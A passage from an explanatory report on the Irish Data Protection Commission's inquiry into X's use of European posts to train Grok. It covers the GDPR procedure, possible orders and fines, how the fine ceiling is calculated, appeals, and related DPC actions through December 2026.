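In a cross-border case, Article 60 of the GDPR then requires the DPC to send the draft to the other regulators concerned. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". The DPC can revise the draft in response, as it did in a 2025 case about Microsoft's handling of a suspended user's request for data. If the DPC does not accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB under Article 65. The EDPB decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its first deadlines, and its ruling binds the DPC. The DPC then has a month to adopt the final decision.

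X has been through this procedure before. In 2020, when it was still Twitter, its case over a late data breach notification became the first dispute the EDPB settled under Article 65. The DPC had proposed a fine of $150,000 to $300,000, and the EDPB told it to raise the amount. The DPC then fined Twitter €450,000, which was its last fine against the company before the Grok inquiry, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again*.

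The EDPB can also order the DPC to investigate further. In December 2022 it told the DPC to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB had exceeded its authority, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. If the DPC leaves sensitive data out of its draft decision on X, another regulator could object and the EDPB could order further investigation. noyb complained to regulators in eight countries besides Ireland, so several of them have a particular reason to read the draft closely.

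### The stage reached

XIUC received its notice of commencement in April 2025 and had answered several rounds of questions by the end of the year. The DPC was still gathering information at that point, according to its annual report, published in June 2026. The inquiry had therefore not reached a preliminary draft.

No later step was publicly known by early December 2026. The DPC normally announces its large cases, so a final decision would probably be known. But it usually shares a preliminary draft only with the parties, so XIUC could have received one during 2026 without any announcement. The absence of a decision is officially confirmed only up to 31 December 2025.

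Other cases suggest the wait could be long. The DPC opened its first inquiry into TikTok's transfers to China in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025. It sent its draft to the other regulators only about ten weeks before the decision, and none of them objected. At the same pace, a decision on X would come in late 2028. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and some take longer. The DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on an Irish hospital laboratory in October 2019 and issued its draft decision in December 2025.

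### X's response

XIUC has at least answered the DPC's questions. The DPC has not published the answers, and X does not appear to have set out a public defence since the inquiry began. Its arguments in the 2024 High Court case are an unreliable guide to its present position, because X made them at short notice to resist an urgent suspension, before the EDPB issued its opinion on AI models.

X did not respond to a request for comment about the DPC's separate inquiry into sexualised images, according to Chan (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. Its owners, SpaceX and xAI, did not immediately respond to questions about the regulatory risks in SpaceX's prospectus, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Neither request was about the training inquiry.

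The closest thing to a public statement is SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In it, the company told investors that AI training had led data protection authorities to adopt "new and evolving interpretations" of the law, with requirements for notices, consents and opt-outs. It also warned that regulatory action could restrict "Grok's development and training". Companies list many possible problems in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission, but it shows that SpaceX considers an order affecting Grok's training possible enough to mention.

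### Possible outcomes

The DPC could conclude that there was no infringement, as it did in August 2025 when it decided a complaint about data that Meta had withheld from a suspended Facebook user. If it finds an infringement, it can reprimand X, order it to change or stop the processing, and fine it. The DPC often combines these measures.

In June 2025 the DPC gave Ireland's Department of Social Protection nine months to establish a valid legal basis for processing biometric data from people's faces, or stop. A similar order could give XIUC a deadline to either justify its use of old posts or exclude them from training. The DPC could also require clearer notices, or filters for health information about people who cannot opt out.

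Improvements made during an inquiry can reduce the penalty. In December 2025 the DPC decided not to order the University of Limerick to fix its email security, because the university had already improved it significantly. After the City of Dublin Education and Training Board accepted every finding, apologised and improved its systems without waiting for an order, the DPC fined it much less than originally proposed. XIUC can point to its opt-out and to the deletion of the 2024 data. It would find it harder to show that it cooperated throughout, since it refused to pause the training until the case reached court.

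### The maximum fine

The GDPR sets two maximum fines, and the one that applies depends on which rule a company breaks. The higher maximum covers breaches of the rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency, the subjects the DPC has named in this inquiry. It is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage determines the limit for any business with turnover above €500 million.

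The calculation uses the turnover of the whole corporate group if its companies form a single economic unit, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in February 2025 in a case called *ILVA*. SpaceX reported revenue of $18,674 million for 2025. That figure includes X and xAI, because SpaceX restated its accounts after buying them. The first two turnover figures in this table are invented to show how much the choice of group matters:

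| Whose turnover counts | Annual turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| XIUC alone | €300 million (invented) | €20 million, because 4% would be only €12 million |
| X and xAI | $3 billion (invented) | $120 million |
| The whole SpaceX group | $18.674 billion (2025) | About $747 million |

The DPC would probably start from the SpaceX figure, but X could reasonably argue that SpaceX did not own it in 2024. In *YKK*, a 2014 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the limit on a fine for conduct before a takeover depended on the acquired company's own turnover. No court has settled whether this reasoning applies to the GDPR. The DPC could reply that Musk controlled all the companies throughout, and cite SpaceX's accounts, which describe the mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". X's argument would also be weaker for any training after SpaceX bought X in February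 2026, if the inquiry covers it.

The maximum fine normally depends on turnover in the last financial year before the decision, so it can change while the inquiry continues. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, with lower payments in the first two months. Six full payments by the end of the year would add $7.5 billion to SpaceX's turnover. This would raise the maximum fine in a 2027 decision by $300 million, even though the revenue is unrelated to European posts.

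Fines are usually far below the limit. The DPC has to consider factors including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. In October 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour and targeting advertising without a valid legal basis. That was roughly 3% of the maximum based on the turnover of LinkedIn's parent, Microsoft. The decision is also relevant to X because the DPC rejected legitimate interests as a basis for that processing, although advertising raises different issues from AI training and LinkedIn has appealed.

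### Whether an order could reach a trained model

The DPC can order a company to erase personal data. To apply that power to Grok's weights, it would need evidence that they still contained personal data from the posts. It also has broader powers to restrict processing or order a company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that a regulator could order the deletion of an AI model if the measure was proportionate and the regulator could not deal with the unlawful data separately.

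In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The DPC is not known to have ordered anything similar.

The DPC would struggle to show that destroying the whole model was proportionate if X used less than 0.001% of European public posts and those posts were a tiny part of Grok's training data. It would have a stronger case if tests showed that the model repeated people's private details and that filters could not prevent this.

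An order might also have little practical effect. XIUC may not control weights that xAI developed in the United States. The DPC could more easily order XIUC to stop offering a particular model to users in Europe. But the models from 2024 are already old, and SpaceX was training Grok-5 by June 2026. Deleting an old model would matter mainly if xAI had built newer ones from its weights. If a newer model had been trained separately on the same posts, the DPC would need an order covering that model too. The DPC also could not recall the published Grok-2 weights that people have already downloaded.

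For these reasons, an order about how X selects and filters posts in future seems more likely than an order to delete Grok.

### How litigation could delay or change the result

A company can go to court before the DPC reaches a final decision. In October 2025 the DPC sent Meta a preliminary draft in a case about a user's 2018 request for data. Two months later, Meta applied for judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. X could try the same if it received an unfavourable draft. Even an unsuccessful challenge could add months to the inquiry, particularly if the court paused it while considering the case.

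After a final decision, a company has 28 days to appeal against a fine, which the court can confirm, replace or cancel. The scope of these appeals is in dispute. In LinkedIn's case, the High Court held a three-day hearing in December 2025 on preliminary questions, including how closely a court should review the DPC's reasoning and whether a company can introduce evidence that it did not give the DPC. The court had not ruled by the end of the year. If the court allowed new evidence, X could hold back technical material about Grok and present it for the first time on appeal.

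A court can also suspend an order, as the High Court did for TikTok. In April 2025 the DPC fined the company €530 million over its transfers of European data to China and ordered it to comply with the GDPR within six months or suspend the transfers. TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to put the orders on hold, arguing that compliance would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The court agreed in November 2025, on condition that TikTok gave users more information and took reasonable steps to have its appeal heard quickly. The DPC appealed against the suspension, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

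By 30 June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The ban had seemed final in April 2025. X could make a similar request if the DPC ordered it to delete a model, and might have a stronger argument than TikTok, because a deleted model could be impossible to restore if X won its appeal.

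The DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. If the company does not appeal, the DPC applies for confirmation. This took six months for the Dublin education board, which did not oppose the application. The DPC imposed more than €530 million in fines during 2025 and collected €125,000, all of it from that board. Fines go to the Irish state, not to the people whose data the company used.

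### Later events outside the inquiry

The DPC has taken up other issues involving Grok since April 2025. On 17 February 2026 it announced the inquiry into sexualised images, also under section 110. That inquiry concerns what people used Grok to create, including apparent images of children, and not X's use of posts as training data. As in this case, the DPC is examining legal basis and the general principles of the GDPR, but it is also examining whether XIUC built in suitable protections and assessed the risks. A finding against XIUC in that inquiry would not establish that it had trained Grok unlawfully.

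In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to a Politico report relayed in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Some coverage suggested a broader halt, such as Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* ("Irish data protection authorities stop Grok training"), although the article goes on to specify third parties' data. The reported pause covers only information that the agent gathered, not X's general use of public posts, and the DPC obtained it by request, without deciding the 2025 inquiry.

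On 4 December 2026 the DPC said that several companies had planned to train models on private communications obtained through AI agents that can connect to services such as email and private messages. The companies promised not to after the DPC intervened (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model*, 2026). The DPC did not name them. Given the timing, X may have been one of them, but the Politico report described training that X had already carried out, while the DPC referred to companies' plans.

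The DPC said that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. It did not say the same of public posts, and it reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training. Its warning about sensitive data is more relevant to X's case. The DPC said companies may use such data for training only "in full compliance with the GDPR", but did not explain how a company could comply when a public post reveals somebody else's illness.
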